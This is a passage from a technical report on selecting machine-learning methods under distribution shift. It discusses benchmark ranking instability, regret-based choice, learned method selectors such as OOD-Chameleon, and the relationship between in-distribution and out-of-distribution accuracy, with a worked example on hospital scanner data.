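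Arrow's theorem covers every possible combination of rankings, but real results may be more orderly. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) describes conditions under which pairwise majorities always give a consistent ranking. One such condition is that the methods can be put in a single order so that, on every dataset, results peak at one method and get worse in both directions from it. For example, this might hold for methods ordered by how strongly they upweight rare groups, if each dataset had one ideal strength.

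Gordienko and colleagues also looked at how often majorities work in practice. They compared models across several metrics on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection. The comparisons gave a consistent ranking on 40 datasets. On another 21, one model beat every other in pairwise comparisons, though the rest had no consistent order. On 18 of the remaining 19, they could narrow the choice to a group whose members all beat every model outside it. A person choosing a method can often use such a shortlist without a full ranking.

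Worst-case regret also depends on which methods are in the comparison. Adding a method that scores 50, 50, 50 and 90 raises the best score on dataset 4 from 79 to 90, even though the method is poor overall. C's largest regret becomes 16 and A's becomes 11, so A replaces C as the safest choice. This change is easier to justify than a change in mean rank, because the new method shows that a better result was possible.

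### Diverse suites have less stable rankings

Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Benchmark Lottery* how much the winner can depend on the choice of tasks. They averaged the scores of about 55 models over every possible set of four of the eight language tasks in SuperGLUE, and the 70 sets produced six different winners. In Long Range Arena, which tests models on long inputs, leaving out a single task changed the leader in two of four cases. They also pointed out that tasks may share images, which gives those images extra weight in an average.

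Zhang and Hardt later measured this instability. Their diversity score is 0 when all tasks rank the models alike and 1 when the rankings agree no more than random ones would. For suites that average scores, they measured sensitivity by replacing some test labels with random ones, which shrinks the gaps between models on a task but should not change their order on it.

Suppose dataset 1 in the example has two equally common classes and half of its test labels become random. The scores on that dataset move halfway towards 50%, to 73.5 for A, 65 for B and 70 for C. A is still best on it, but B now has the best mean across datasets (69.0) and A has the worst (68.1).

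For suites that average scores, Zhang and Hardt searched for the label changes that would most alter the overall ranking. For suites that use win rates, they searched for the weaker models whose addition would most change the order of the top fifth. More diverse suites were more sensitive to these changes. The correlation between diversity and the share of model pairs whose order reversed was 0.96 for suites that average scores and 0.61 for suites that use win rates. On OpenLLM, a leaderboard for language models with a diversity of 0.82, the worst changes reversed 54% of all pairs. On SuperGLUE, with a diversity of 0.13, they reversed 12%.

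These are worst cases, which ordinary changes to a suite may never approach. But even under milder changes that left at least half of each task's labels intact, one model could move through 45% of OpenLLM's ranking. The plots behind the correlations include artificial suites at both extremes of diversity, which may make the correlations stronger. Social Foundations of Computation's *BenchBench* (2024), a Python package from the same research group, lets others run these checks on their own suites.

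The trade-off matters for OOD suites because they are supposed to contain different kinds of shift. A suite of near-copies of Waterbirds would produce a stable ranking, but that ranking would apply mostly to problems like Waterbirds. A varied suite covers the problems of more users, but its overall winner depends more on how the designer weights the datasets.

Oh (2026), in *Position*, applied three checks to ten public leaderboards, none specific to OOD methods. The checks require the model with the better average to lead by more than 0.2 standard deviations of the task-by-task differences, win on more than 60% of tasks, and keep its lead when any 20% or fewer of the tasks are removed. More than half of the comparisons among top models failed at least one check. On a language benchmark with 57 subjects, the failure rate was about the same with seven subjects as with all 57, so adding tasks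 did not make the leads more reliable.

In the example, A's lead over B fails the first two checks. The differences are 17, −8, −8 and 4, with a mean of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 11.9, so the ratio is only 0.1, and A wins on just half of the datasets. Removing a single dataset puts B ahead, and the lead passes the third check only because that dataset is 25% of the suite.

### Testing a recommendation on a held-out dataset

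The test that matters most to someone choosing a method is whether the winner on some datasets does well on another. Hold out one dataset, pick the method with the best average on the rest, and record its regret on the one held out. Then repeat this for every dataset. The example gives these results:

| Held-out dataset | Best average on the others | Best on the held-out dataset | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
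| 1 | B | A | 17 |
| 2 | A | B | 8 |
| 3 | A | B | 8 |
| 4 | C | A | 5 |

In this suite, choosing a method by its average over the other datasets gives an average regret of 9.5 points, which is worse than the 4.6 points expected from choosing one of the three methods at random. With only four datasets, the test can exaggerate the problem, because holding out a method's best dataset also removes the strongest evidence for that method.

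The same test gives a much better result for the four diversity-shift datasets in *OoD-Bench*. Among RSC, MMD, ERDG and ERM, whose regrets appeared earlier, RSC has the best average whichever dataset one holds out, so the held-out regret is never more than 0.9 points. Always choosing ERM gives an average regret of 0.9 points, compared with about 0.4 for RSC. This result is somewhat optimistic, because three of the four methods were included only because they performed best on at least one of these datasets.

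Closely related datasets should be held out together. If someone holds out Citybirds but keeps Waterbirds, which has the same construction and group sizes, the test mostly shows whether a ranking carries over to a near-copy.

### A pooled leaderboard for fault diagnosis

Two recent studies show in more detail how an overall ranking can mislead. The mechanism is general, but neither study uses OOD benchmarks, so their error rates may not apply to OOD methods.

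When an online service fails, engineers can use software to rank its components by how likely each is to have caused the fault. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, ran 16 diagnosis methods on 11 subsystems (separate applications or traffic scenarios) from three benchmark families. They held out each subsystem in turn and ranked the published methods by their average on the rest of its family. They then checked each pair of adjacent methods in that ranking.

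In 8 of 36 pairs, the higher-ranked method was less accurate on the held-out subsystem. Eleven of the pairs included ε-Diagnosis, which was consistently poor, and the ranking was correct for all of those. The error rate among the other 25 pairs was 32%. This fits the pattern in OOD results, where very poor methods are easier to identify than the best one.

The top-ranked method was a safer choice than these errors suggest. It had regret on only 3 of the 11 held-out subsystems, and the largest regret was 0.125 on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, or one case out of eight. When Hu and colleagues added simple rules and the benchmarks' own baselines to the list, the top-ranked method had regret on 9 of the 11 subsystems, and the largest regret rose to 0.375.

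The clearest failure comes from a second release of data for three of the applications. CIRCA had the best average accuracy of the published methods, 0.663, but scored 0.544 on the Train Ticket application. SimpleRCA, a simple rule-based method, scored 0.800 there, so choosing CIRCA gives a regret of 0.256. Hu and colleagues included Train Ticket when they picked CIRCA as the overall winner, but holding it out would have led to the same choice, because CIRCA also had the best average of the published methods on the other two applications.

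Hu and colleagues suggest comparing a lead with its spread, meaning its standard deviation across subsystems. Oh's first check uses the same ratio, but with a threshold of 0.2 instead of 1. Fourteen of the 15 leads larger than their spread held on every subsystem, while six of the eight leads smaller than their spread reversed on at least one.

Much of this pattern follows from arithmetic, because with three subsystems a lead more than 1.16 times its spread cannot reverse on any of them, and with four the limit is 1.5 times. Comparing the lead with its spread also did not help predict results on a new subsystem. When Hu and colleagues calculated both without the held-out subsystem, the ranking was wrong for 4 of the 19 pairs whose lead exceeded the spread, and for 4 of the other 17. The spread is still worth reporting because it shows how much the lead varies across the datasets already tested,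 which an average hides.

A method that leads on every dataset can still fail when something the datasets have in common changes. BARO was the best published method on all three applications in the first release, with an accuracy of 0.848 on the Sock Shop application. On Sock Shop in the second release, it scored 0.067, while CIRCA scored 0.778. The new data included measurements of disk activity, and BARO ranked the database's disk activity as the most likely cause in 81 of 90 cases, whatever the actual fault was.

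### Leaving out part of a suite

In *DataFlex-RL*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared ways of choosing and weighting the data used to train a language model with reinforcement learning. They scored nine configurations of one model on five mathematics, four logic and three science benchmarks. One summary gave the three domains equal weight. Another averaged the five mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark, and left out logic.

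The configurations topk and diffband led when the summary excluded logic, while gfpo and difffilter led when all three domains counted equally. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.33. Leaving out any single benchmark had much less effect, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.98.

Liang and colleagues attribute the change mainly to the missing logic benchmarks. However, the smaller summary also dropped two of the three science benchmarks, and diffband's results suggest that this mattered too. Including logic should have helped diffband, which had the highest logic score. It probably ranked lower in the balanced summary because its science score was the lowest.

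Noise may also explain some of the disagreement. With nine configurations, chance alone would produce a correlation of −0.33 or stronger, in either direction, about 39% of the time. When logic was excluded, the averages differed by only 0.9 points, with three seeds per configuration. In a larger experiment with 12 seeds and a different version of the model, none of the eight selection and weighting methods was clearly better than ordinary sampling. The results are good evidence that changing the mix of tasks can change which option scores highest, but weak evidence that any of the top scorers is really better.

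### When averaging is defensible

Averaging makes sense for someone who must choose one default for many users with varied needs, such as the developer of a software library. If the suite resembles the users' mix of problems and a point matters about equally to all of them, the method with the best mean gives the lowest average regret. An individual user may still do badly. In the example, A's mean regret is 4 points because half of the users lose 8 points and the other half lose nothing.

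Combining the results into one recommendation is also reasonable when the differences between methods are too small to matter. If every plausible choice is within a point of the best on every dataset, the user can choose the cheapest or simplest method, even if the ranking is disputed. Checking each dataset is important because large differences in opposite directions can cancel out in the average. Similarly, a good average on one dataset may hide a group of examples on which the model fails.

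A single recommendation is easiest to justify when one method stays near the top everywhere, even if it rarely wins. Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, show that common ways of summarising results across datasets favour such methods. They added an imaginary model to *TabArena*'s results for 27 models on 51 datasets. When it came sixth on every dataset, it had the best average rank. When it came first on just over half of the datasets and last on the rest, it ranked outside the top ten on four of the five main summaries.

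Steady ranks are desirable in a default, but they don't guarantee small regret, because the method in sixth place could be half a point behind the best or ten. Relying on a default also means losing the advantages of specialist models. Tschalzev and colleagues found that nine of the 27 real models were each the only one to reach the best performance on at least one dataset. Some of these, such as CatBoost, also did badly on many others. Someone with enough labelled data to test a few methods should therefore include some specialists along with the default.

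## Choosing a training method for a new dataset from past results

An average over benchmarks can give a sensible default, but people with a particular dataset want a method that fits it. In 2021, Wiles and colleagues concluded that nobody could pick the best method in advance from the dataset alone. Results depended on exactly which attribute changed, and people often can't tell which kind of shift they will face.

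Two research groups have since tried to do better. One finds the benchmark most similar to the new dataset and uses the method that performed best on it, and the other trains a model to choose the method. Both assume that algorithms perform similarly on similar problems, which *An experimental survey and Perspective View on Meta-Learning for Automated Algorithms Selection* (2025) describes as the basis of such work. The hard part is measuring similarity in a way that makes this assumption true.

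### Four tips and their exceptions

Wiles and colleagues offered four practical tips:

1. Try standard augmentation first, provided that the alterations imitate real variation. If they don't, the model may waste capacity on learning to ignore changes it will never meet. Colour changes were essential on Shapes3D and MPI3D, where the objects vary in colour, but harmful on the hospital images of Camelyon17. Wiles and colleagues know of no way to pick the right alterations without trying many of them.
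2. If standard augmentation doesn't help, learn the augmentation from data, as CycleGAN does. This requires attribute labels. It helped most under spurious correlation and less when attribute values were rare or missing in training.
3. Use pretraining. It greatly improved accuracy on the four simple datasets, but not always on Camelyon17 or iWildCam.
4. Expect little from more complex methods. DANN was generally the best of these, but it was rarely much better than standard augmentation.

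The exception to the third tip may apply only to pretraining on ImageNet. Wiles and colleagues tested no other kind and left self-supervised pretraining for later work. In the sequel to *WILDS*, pretraining with SwAV on the hospitals' own images raised accuracy on Camelyon17 by about 20 points. ImageNet photographs may be too different from microscope slides.

The tips give the hospital group a sensible order for trying methods. They aren't enough to choose a method, because most of the exceptions to them occur on the two realistic datasets, one of which is the hospital data.

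### Copying the winner from the nearest benchmark

For a new dataset with spurious correlations, Bell and colleagues suggest computing K, which measures how much reweighting helps the worst group. They then suggest finding the valid benchmark with the closest K and using the method that did best there.

They tested the rule by treating each of eight datasets as new. They compared it with GroupDRO, which had the best average over all benchmarks, and resampling, which had the best average over valid benchmarks. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent. The last row was calculated for this report from their eight results.

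| New dataset | GroupDRO | Resampling | Winner on the nearest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.4 (CBLoss, from CheXpert) |
| CheXpert | 71.8 | 74.2 | 74.0 (reweighting, from Citybirds) |
| Citybirds | 89.5 | 88.2 | 88.5 (LISA, from Waterbirds) |
| Colored MNIST | 70.8 | 71.0 | 71.1 (LISA, from Waterbirds) |
| MetaShift | 75.9 | 80.0 | 72.3 (LISA, from Colored MNIST) |
| NICO++ | 33.3 | 35.6 | 35.6 (resampling, from MetaShift) |
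| Waterbirds | 84.8 | 85.6 | 86.7 (reweighting, from Citybirds) |
| Dollar Street | 58.7 | 58.8 | 59.3 (focal loss, from NICO++) |
| Mean | 71.5 | 72.3 | 71.8 |

CBLoss gives more weight to rare classes, and focal loss gives more weight to difficult examples.

The nearest-benchmark rule is best or tied for best on five of the eight datasets, but resampling has the higher mean because the rule scores 7.7 points lower on MetaShift. Without MetaShift, the rule's mean would be 0.5 points higher than resampling's. MetaShift's worst group seems to have only 65 test images, so the 7.7-point difference corresponds to five images, which is too few to decide which approach is better on average.

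Regret, the gap between the chosen method's score and the best method's, gives a clearer reason for caution. Bell and colleagues also report the best score of any method for seven of the datasets, all except Dollar Street. On these seven, the largest regret is 2.4 points for always using resampling, 4.5 for always using GroupDRO and 7.7 for the nearest-benchmark rule.

However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to the rule because the two averages appear to include results from the dataset treated as new, while the rule uses only other datasets. Dollar Street seems to be the only dataset left out of the averages. The rule did best there, but only by 0.4 points.

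MetaShift also shows how the rule can fail. Its K is 0.18, and the nearest valid benchmark, Colored MNIST, has a K of 0.80. NICO++ is almost as close on the other side, at −0.47. Animals vs. Plants has a K of 0.22, but it failed the validity tests. GroupDRO, which won on Animals vs. Plants, would have scored 3.6 points more on MetaShift than LISA did. With so few benchmarks, the nearest one can be quite different from the new dataset, and the rule doesn't limit how different. Even a very close match can be ambiguous, since Waterbirds and Citybirds have the same K to two decimal places, but LISA won on one and reweighting on the other.

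The rule also requires computing K, which takes group labels, two trained models and labelled examples from the worst group. Someone who has all this already knows whether reweighting beats ERM on their own data, which is more direct evidence than a result from another dataset. The nearest benchmark adds only tentative evidence about the other methods.

In the same experiments, four methods had high worst-group accuracy and varied little between benchmarks: reweighting, resampling, GroupDRO and CRT, which retrains a network's last layer on balanced data. All four give more influence to examples that ERM tends to neglect. They make a reasonable shortlist for a dataset with known groups, whatever its K.

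### Learning to choose from hundreds of small datasets

Jiang and Teney wanted to choose a method before training any model on the new data. Their system, OOD-Chameleon, is a small network that takes a description of a training set and predicts which methods will work well on it. To train it, they needed many datasets for which they already knew which methods worked well, so they created these datasets themselves.

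They drew 720 small datasets from CelebA, whose face photographs have many labelled attributes. Each dataset has 200, 500 or 1,000 training images, two classes and one attribute with two values. For example, the model might have to recognise whether a mouth is open when this is correlated with wearing lipstick. Jiang and Teney set three proportions: the share *s* of examples where class and attribute agree, the share *l* in the first class, and the share *c* with the first attribute value. A value of 0.5 means no shift, because the test sets contain all four groups equally often. These shares determine the size of every group. With *n* examples, the group with the first class and the first attribute value has

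*n*<sub>11</sub> = *n* (*s* + *l* + *c* − 1) / 2

members, and the other groups follow by subtraction. For 500 images with *s* = 0.8, *l* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.6, the group sizes are 250, 50, 50 and 150. Some combinations are impossible because a group would need a negative number of images.

The network's description of a dataset includes the number of training examples, these three shares and the availability of the spurious feature, which is how easily a model can pick it up. In experiments with artificial data, it also includes the number of input dimensions. For images, Jiang and Teney estimate availability from the features *z* that a pretrained network computes:

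*r* = Σ ‖*z*<sub>*i*</sub> − μ<sub>class(*i*)</sub>‖ / Σ ‖*z*<sub>*i*</sub> − μ<sub>attribute(*i*)</sub>‖

Here μ is the average of the features over all images with the same class or the same attribute value. If images with lipstick form a tight cluster while images with open mouths are spread out, *r* is high, and lipstick will be easier for the model to use than mouth shape.

Jiang and Teney then trained a model on each dataset with each of five methods:

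- ERM
- GroupDRO
- oversampling, which repeats examples from small groups
- undersampling, which discards examples from large groups
- logits adjustment, which changes the loss so that the model has to separate examples from small groups by a wider margin

They marked method *m* as suitable (*Y*<sub>*m*</sub> = 1) if its worst-group error was within 0.05, or five percentage points, of the lowest, and as unsuitable (*Y*<sub>*m*</sub> = 0) otherwise. If the five errors were 58%, 52%, 52%, 48% and 53%, every method except ERM would be suitable. The network learns to predict a probability *p*<sub>*m*</sub> of suitability for each method by minimizing

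−Σ<sub>*m*</sub> [ *Y*<sub>*m*</sub> log *p*<sub>*m*</sub> + (1 − *Y*<sub>*m*</sub>) log(1 − *p*<sub>*m*</sub>) ].

On a new dataset, the user trains a model with the method that has the highest predicted probability. The tolerance keeps the network from learning differences that are mostly noise. Its exact size made little difference on CelebA, where varying it from 0 to 10 points changed the average error by at most 0.7 points.

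### How much the learned choice helps

Jiang and Teney trained the selector on about 600 of the CelebA datasets and tested it on the remaining 150 or so. They also tested it on small datasets drawn from MetaShift, Colored MNIST and Office-Home, none of which it had seen in training. The table shows average worst-group error, in percent, for models that use features from a pretrained ResNet18.

| Test datasets | One method chosen on the training datasets | Best single method in hindsight | Learned choice | Best method for each dataset |
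|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 51.3 | 49.8 | 47.7 | 44.9 |
| MetaShift | 42.4 | 40.1 | 39.0 | 36.4 |
| Colored MNIST | 25.1 | – | 23.5 | 21.1 |
| Office-Home | 18.2 | – | 17.9 | 14.8 |

On CelebA, the best single method was undersampling, with an error of 49.8%. The learned choice reduced this by 2.1 points, while a perfect choice would have reduced it by 4.9. On MetaShift, the learned choice reduced error by 1.1 points out of a possible 3.7. With CLIP features, it improved on the best single method by 2.3 points on CelebA and 0.8 on MetaShift. These improvements are modest, but they are averages over many datasets and don't require training extra models on the new data.

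The last column overstates how much better a selector could do, because it takes the lowest of five noisy errors after the fact, while a selector must choose in advance. The smallest test sets have only 25 images per group, so one image changes a group's error by 4 points.

Office-Home is the most realistic test in the table. Jiang and Teney picked pairs of objects and pairs of styles at random and kept whatever imbalance the images had, rather than controlling the shifts. On this test, the learned choice beat one fixed method chosen on the training datasets by only 0.3 points with ResNet18, and by 0.9 points with CLIP.

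Jiang and Teney tested a selector that, like the nearest-benchmark rule, copies the answer from the most similar training datasets. On CelebA with ResNet18, its error was 49.3%, only 0.5 points better than always undersampling, even though it had hundreds of datasets to copy from. Bell and colleagues had only about ten benchmarks and a single measure of similarity. A decision tree, which applies a short series of tests to the dataset's properties, did nearly as well as the network, with an error of 48.1%.

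### The rules in the decision tree

A user can read a decision tree directly, so Jiang and Teney turned theirs into advice:

- If the shifts are mild, use ERM or oversampling.
- If the shifts are severe and the dataset is not too small, use undersampling.
- GroupDRO is also useful when the shifts are fairly large and there are enough examples.
- If the shifts are fairly large but there are few examples, use logits adjustment.

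The role of dataset size makes sense because undersampling shrinks every group to the size of the smallest, while logits adjustment keeps all the images. If 1,000 images form groups of 450, 450, 50 and 50, undersampling keeps 200 of them. With 200 images in the same proportions, it keeps only 40, which is very little to learn from.

The rules overlap, since both undersampling and GroupDRO suit larger datasets with severe shifts. "Small" is also relative to the datasets in the experiments, which had between 200 and 1,000 images. The selector remained accurate on CelebA datasets of 2,000 and 3,000 images, but the same thresholds may not apply to a dataset of 100,000.

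The most informative questions also varied with the pretrained model. Label shift and availability were among the three that mattered most with both ResNet18 and CLIP, but the other was dataset size with ResNet18 and spurious correlation with CLIP. The rules are therefore better for making a shortlist than for choosing a single method.

### Where the learned choice may not apply

The selector needs an attribute label for each training example. Jiang and Teney tried to infer these labels by dividing each class into clusters of similar images. On CelebA, the share of datasets for which the selector picked a suitable method fell only from 75.0% to 73.2% with ResNet18, and from 78.5% to 72.0% with CLIP. A user could therefore choose a method without attribute labels, but every candidate except ERM uses groups in training, so the user would have to rely on the inferred groups there too. Even human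 labels may miss the relevant attribute, as *Avoiding Spurious Correlations* found for standard benchmarks.

All the datasets have two classes and two attribute values, and most have artificial proportions. None has an unseen domain like the fifth hospital, which has no group in the training data to count. Jiang and Teney expect the selector to work only for shifts like those it was trained on. They did not test it on *WILDS* but call such a test a crucial next step.

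The five candidates also leave out augmentation and different kinds of pretraining, the two families that often gave large gains in the experiments by Wiles and colleagues. Most of the models in Jiang and Teney's experiments train only a last layer on fixed features, and their errors are high. On CelebA with ResNet18, the learned choice has an average worst-group error of 47.7%, when guessing between two classes would be wrong about half the time in each group. Training the whole network reduced this to 34.8%, and the best possible choices would have given 32.3%. Jiang and Teney don't report any single method's error in that experiment, so we can't tell how much the selector helped.

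The 720 CelebA datasets also have limited variety, since they come from one collection of photographs and only four pairs of class and attribute. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) shows why this matters in optimization, where people choose an algorithm for finding the lowest value of a function. Models learned to predict performance from 2,300 examples based on 23 functions, then made predictions for a 24th. In all 36 experimental conditions, the predictions were worse than using the overall average, so thousands of examples didn't make up for having only 23 functions. OOD-Chameleon did carry over to MetaShift, but its smaller gains there and on Office-Home suggest that more varied sources would help.

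A selector can also appear to work by always picking the same strong method. *Evaluating Real-World Generalizability of Algorithm Selection Models* (2026), also about optimization, found that selectors trained on benchmarks with one dominant algorithm typically learned to favour it. OOD-Chameleon avoids this problem, as it picked each of its five methods about as often as that method was the best choice. The optimization study also found that selectors trained on several benchmarks together did better on real-world problems. Training on several benchmarks would be a natural way to extend OOD-Chameleon.

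### When a spurious correlation can be removed at all

Choosing the right method can't help if the training data don't reveal which features are spurious. This is a particular problem for invariance methods such as IRM, which look for features whose link to the label is the same across environments (hospitals, for example). In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) used a simplified model to work out when such features can be found. They assume that the data follow normal distributions and that *k* of the input's *d* dimensions are invariant and the rest are spurious.

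The most important condition is that the relationship between spurious features and the label differs across environments. Suppose tumour slides are darker than healthy ones by the same amount at all four hospitals, but only because of how each laboratory prepares them. Darkness then looks just as reliable as the shape of the cells, and we cannot tell that it is spurious however many slides we collect from these hospitals. Zhou and colleagues measure the relevant differences between environments with a number γ, which is zero in this example.

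When the environments do differ, the number of examples needed from each one is proportional to

*n*\* ∝ *k*(*d* − *k*) / (|*E*| γ²),

where |*E*| is the number of environments. Well below this number, any method can make large errors. Well above it, the best possible method becomes steadily more accurate. Halving γ means that each hospital must supply four times as many slides. Doubling the number of hospitals while γ stays the same halves the slides needed from each, so the total doesn't change. A few very different hospitals can therefore be worth more than many similar ones.

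The formula also assumes that the environments vary in every spurious direction. Four hospitals can differ in at most three independent directions, so their images might vary in darkness, hue and sharpness but not in a fourth spurious feature. In general, the guarantee requires at least *d* − *k* + 1 environments, although fewer may be enough if the spurious features have a simpler structure.

Having enough data may still not be sufficient, because the search for the invariant features can take too long. Zhou and colleagues constructed cases where trying every possibility works with a moderate amount of data, but where any fast method would also solve another problem that they assume to be hard. These are worst cases. They list four conditions under which faster methods can work:

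- Only a few features are invariant.
- A matrix that compares the environments clearly separates invariant from spurious directions.
- Simple statistics, such as correlations with the label, change between environments for spurious features but not for invariant ones.
- Invariant and spurious features are uncorrelated within each environment.

Zhou and colleagues also propose a practical check, which is to train a model with ERM, take the features just before its last layer, and calculate each feature's correlation with the label in every environment. A feature with correlations of 0.6, 0.5, 0.1 and −0.2 at four hospitals has a range of 0.8 and is probably unreliable. One whose correlations all lie between 0.4 and 0.5 is more likely to be useful. If the median range over all features is small, they advise collecting data from more varied environments before collecting more from similar ones.

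The evidence that this check helps to choose a method is weak. On Waterbirds, the median range rose from 0.22 to 0.42 between two versions of the data, and IRM's worst-group accuracy rose from 74% to 86%. But the second version had a much weaker spurious correlation, which makes the task easier for any method. ERM improved from 68% to 84%, so IRM's lead over ERM shrank from 6 points to 2. On CelebA, it shrank from 6 points to 1. GroupDRO had higher worst-group accuracy than IRM in both versions of both datasets. Results were generally better when the median range was larger, but the case for choosing IRM was no stronger.

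### A worked choice

Suppose the hospital group has 1,000 labelled slides from two scanners, and will continue to use both.

| | Scanner A | Scanner B |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 260 | 40 |
| Healthy | 60 | 640 |

The degree of spurious correlation is 0.9, the share of tumour slides is 0.30, and the share from scanner A is 0.32. The group worries most about tumour slides from scanner B, because a model could learn to classify slides from that scanner as healthy.

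Past results are relevant here because the training data includes every combination of the two classes and two scanners. The four tips suggest starting from a model pretrained on pathology images and testing augmentation that imitates the colour differences between the scanners. The group makes these choices first, then uses the same starting model and augmentation for every method it compares.

The decision-tree rules point to undersampling or GroupDRO, because the correlation is strong and 1,000 slides is a large dataset for those experiments. But undersampling would keep only 40 slides per group, or 160 in total.

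To find the nearest benchmark, the group trains ResNet-50 with ERM and with reweighting, because the published K values for images come from that network. It divides the slides into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four, so that all 40 tumour slides from scanner B count. ERM typically gives the correct label for these slides a probability of 0.42, and reweighting gives it 0.66, so

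K = log(0.66 / 0.42) = 0.45.

The nearest valid benchmark is MetaShift, at 0.18, where resampling performed best. If K had been 0.50, the nearest would have been Colored MNIST, where LISA performed best. The group can't measure K precisely enough with only 40 slides to rely on this match, so it is weak evidence for resampling. Resampling is still worth including because its regret was small on all seven benchmarks where one can calculate it.

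The group now compares four methods, using the same splits and tuning budget for each. It chooses their settings using only the slides in each training portion, to avoid favouring methods that gain more from tuning. Every method performs worst on tumour slides from scanner B.

| Method | Correct out of 40 | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 18 | 45.0% |
| Undersampling | 28 | 70.0% |
| Resampling | 30 | 75.0% |
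| GroupDRO | 31 | 77.5% |

ERM is clearly worse, but the other three are within three slides of each other, which is too close to rank. The group chooses resampling because it uses all 1,000 slides, has fewer settings to tune than GroupDRO, and has the better record on other datasets. If GroupDRO's lead of one slide is real, the regret is 2.5 points. Collecting another 40 tumour slides from scanner B would probably be more useful than testing more methods, since it would double the size of the weakest group and make the next comparison more precise.

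The choice would be different if the group planned to buy a third scanner. The group sizes and K describe only scanners A and B, so the group could not use them to judge how well a method would work on the new one. It would do better to focus on pretraining and augmentation, and to compare methods by training on one scanner's data and testing on the other's.

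## Choosing by in-distribution accuracy or by unlabelled target data

In the worked choice above, the hospital group could compare methods directly because it had labelled slides from both scanners. It has no labelled slides from its fifth hospital. Instead of depending on published rankings, it could train models with different methods, test them on held-out slides from the four known hospitals, and keep the most accurate. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz use the same criterion, training-domain validation, to choose settings within a method. It can replace method rankings only if higher ID accuracy goes with higher OOD accuracy.

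### Accuracy on the line

Often it does. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers. When they plotted OOD accuracy against ID accuracy, the models for many datasets lay close to a single line. The line is straight only after a probit transformation, which replaces an accuracy *p* with Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*), the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability *p*. This turns 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. The fitted line is

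Φ<sup>−1</sup>(OOD accuracy) ≈ *a* · Φ<sup>−1</sup>(ID accuracy) + *b*.

If *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 0, a model with 84.1% ID accuracy should reach Φ(0.7) = 75.8% on the OOD data, and one with 97.7% should reach Φ(1.4) = 91.9%.

The table shows R², the share of the variation in transformed OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Shift | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs to a new collection of the same kind | 1,060 | 0.997 |
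| ImageNet photographs to a new collection of the same kind | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images to later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs to new cameras, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs to new cameras, models without pretraining | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing a model's settings, training time or amount of training data usually moved it along the line rather than off it. Miller and colleagues left open whether training methods designed for distribution shift could lift models above the line.

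They also proved that a line appears in a simple case. Suppose that the examples of two classes scatter evenly around two opposite points, and that the shift multiplies the distance between those points by α, multiplies the scatter by γ, and moves the points in a random direction. In data with many dimensions, that random movement has almost no effect on a linear classifier trained without knowledge of its direction, so all such classifiers lie near a line with slope α/γ. The result no longer holds if the shift acts on the features that the models use, as when a spurious correlation changes.

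A high R² is less useful for choosing among good models than it looks, because the models in these plots range from very poor to excellent. Suppose OOD accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the probit scale and R² is 0.984. The standard deviation of models around the line is then 0.5 · √0.016 = 0.063, or about 2.4 points at an accuracy of 60%. A model with a predicted lead of 1 point over another is actually ahead only about 61% of the time, compared with about 93% for a predicted lead of 5 points.

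The hospital dataset, Camelyon17, is an exception to the pattern. Models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Neither averaging each model over ten training runs nor pretraining on ImageNet removed the variation, but strong augmentation reduced it.

### What predicted OOD accuracy on 172 dataset pairs

Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, looked for the line in 172 pairs of ID and OOD datasets. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks of nine pretrained architectures, with different augmentations and amounts of data. They found four patterns:

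- OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy.
- Models have nearly the same ID accuracy but very different OOD accuracies.
- Every model fails on the OOD data, whatever its ID accuracy.
- The two accuracies have no clear relation.

The pattern depended mostly on the task. The plots in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* show a clear relation for almost all pairs from Office-Home and DomainNet, but none for Terra Incognita.

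Wenzel and colleagues compared ways of predicting which models would do best on OOD data. Among measures that need only ID data, accuracy was the best predictor on average. Calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, did not predict OOD accuracy. Accuracy on artificially corrupted images did predict it, but added little once ID accuracy was known.

Choosing an architecture by ID accuracy would also have worked well on average. DeiT, a vision transformer, had the lowest average error both in distribution (10.1%) and out of distribution (36.4%), and the other eight architectures ranked in nearly the same order on both. But architectures with equal ID accuracy can differ out of distribution. ViT-B and ResNet50 both had an average ID error of 12.4%, while their OOD errors were 38.4% and 40.6%.

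Accuracy averaged over the other out-of-distribution datasets from the same task predicted out-of-distribution performance better than anything measured on in-distribution data. For the hospital group, this favours leave-one-domain-out validation.

Wenzel and colleagues never saw out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy fall systematically as in-distribution (ID) accuracy rose, so they advised people who want better OOD accuracy to focus on ID accuracy.

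### Inverse correlations

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and Abbasnejad, 2022) reports the missing inverse correlation on Camelyon17, a dataset Wenzel and colleagues had also used. Teney and colleagues took ten networks that differed only in their random seed, retrained the last layer of each, and measured ID and OOD accuracy after every pass through the data. In nearly every network, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose.

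The changes in ID accuracy were small, so Teney and colleagues also trained sets of 24 last layers with a penalty that made them rely on different features. These layers covered a much wider range of accuracies. In the clearest cases, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a point and then fell.

They argue that earlier studies missed this because of how those studies sampled models. When they kept only the ordinary models from the last pass and put all ten networks in one plot, the falling trends disappeared. The plot showed a vertical line instead, as in the earlier study, because OOD accuracy differed much more between networks than within one. Testing many architectures doesn't necessarily help, since different architectures often prefer the same simple features.

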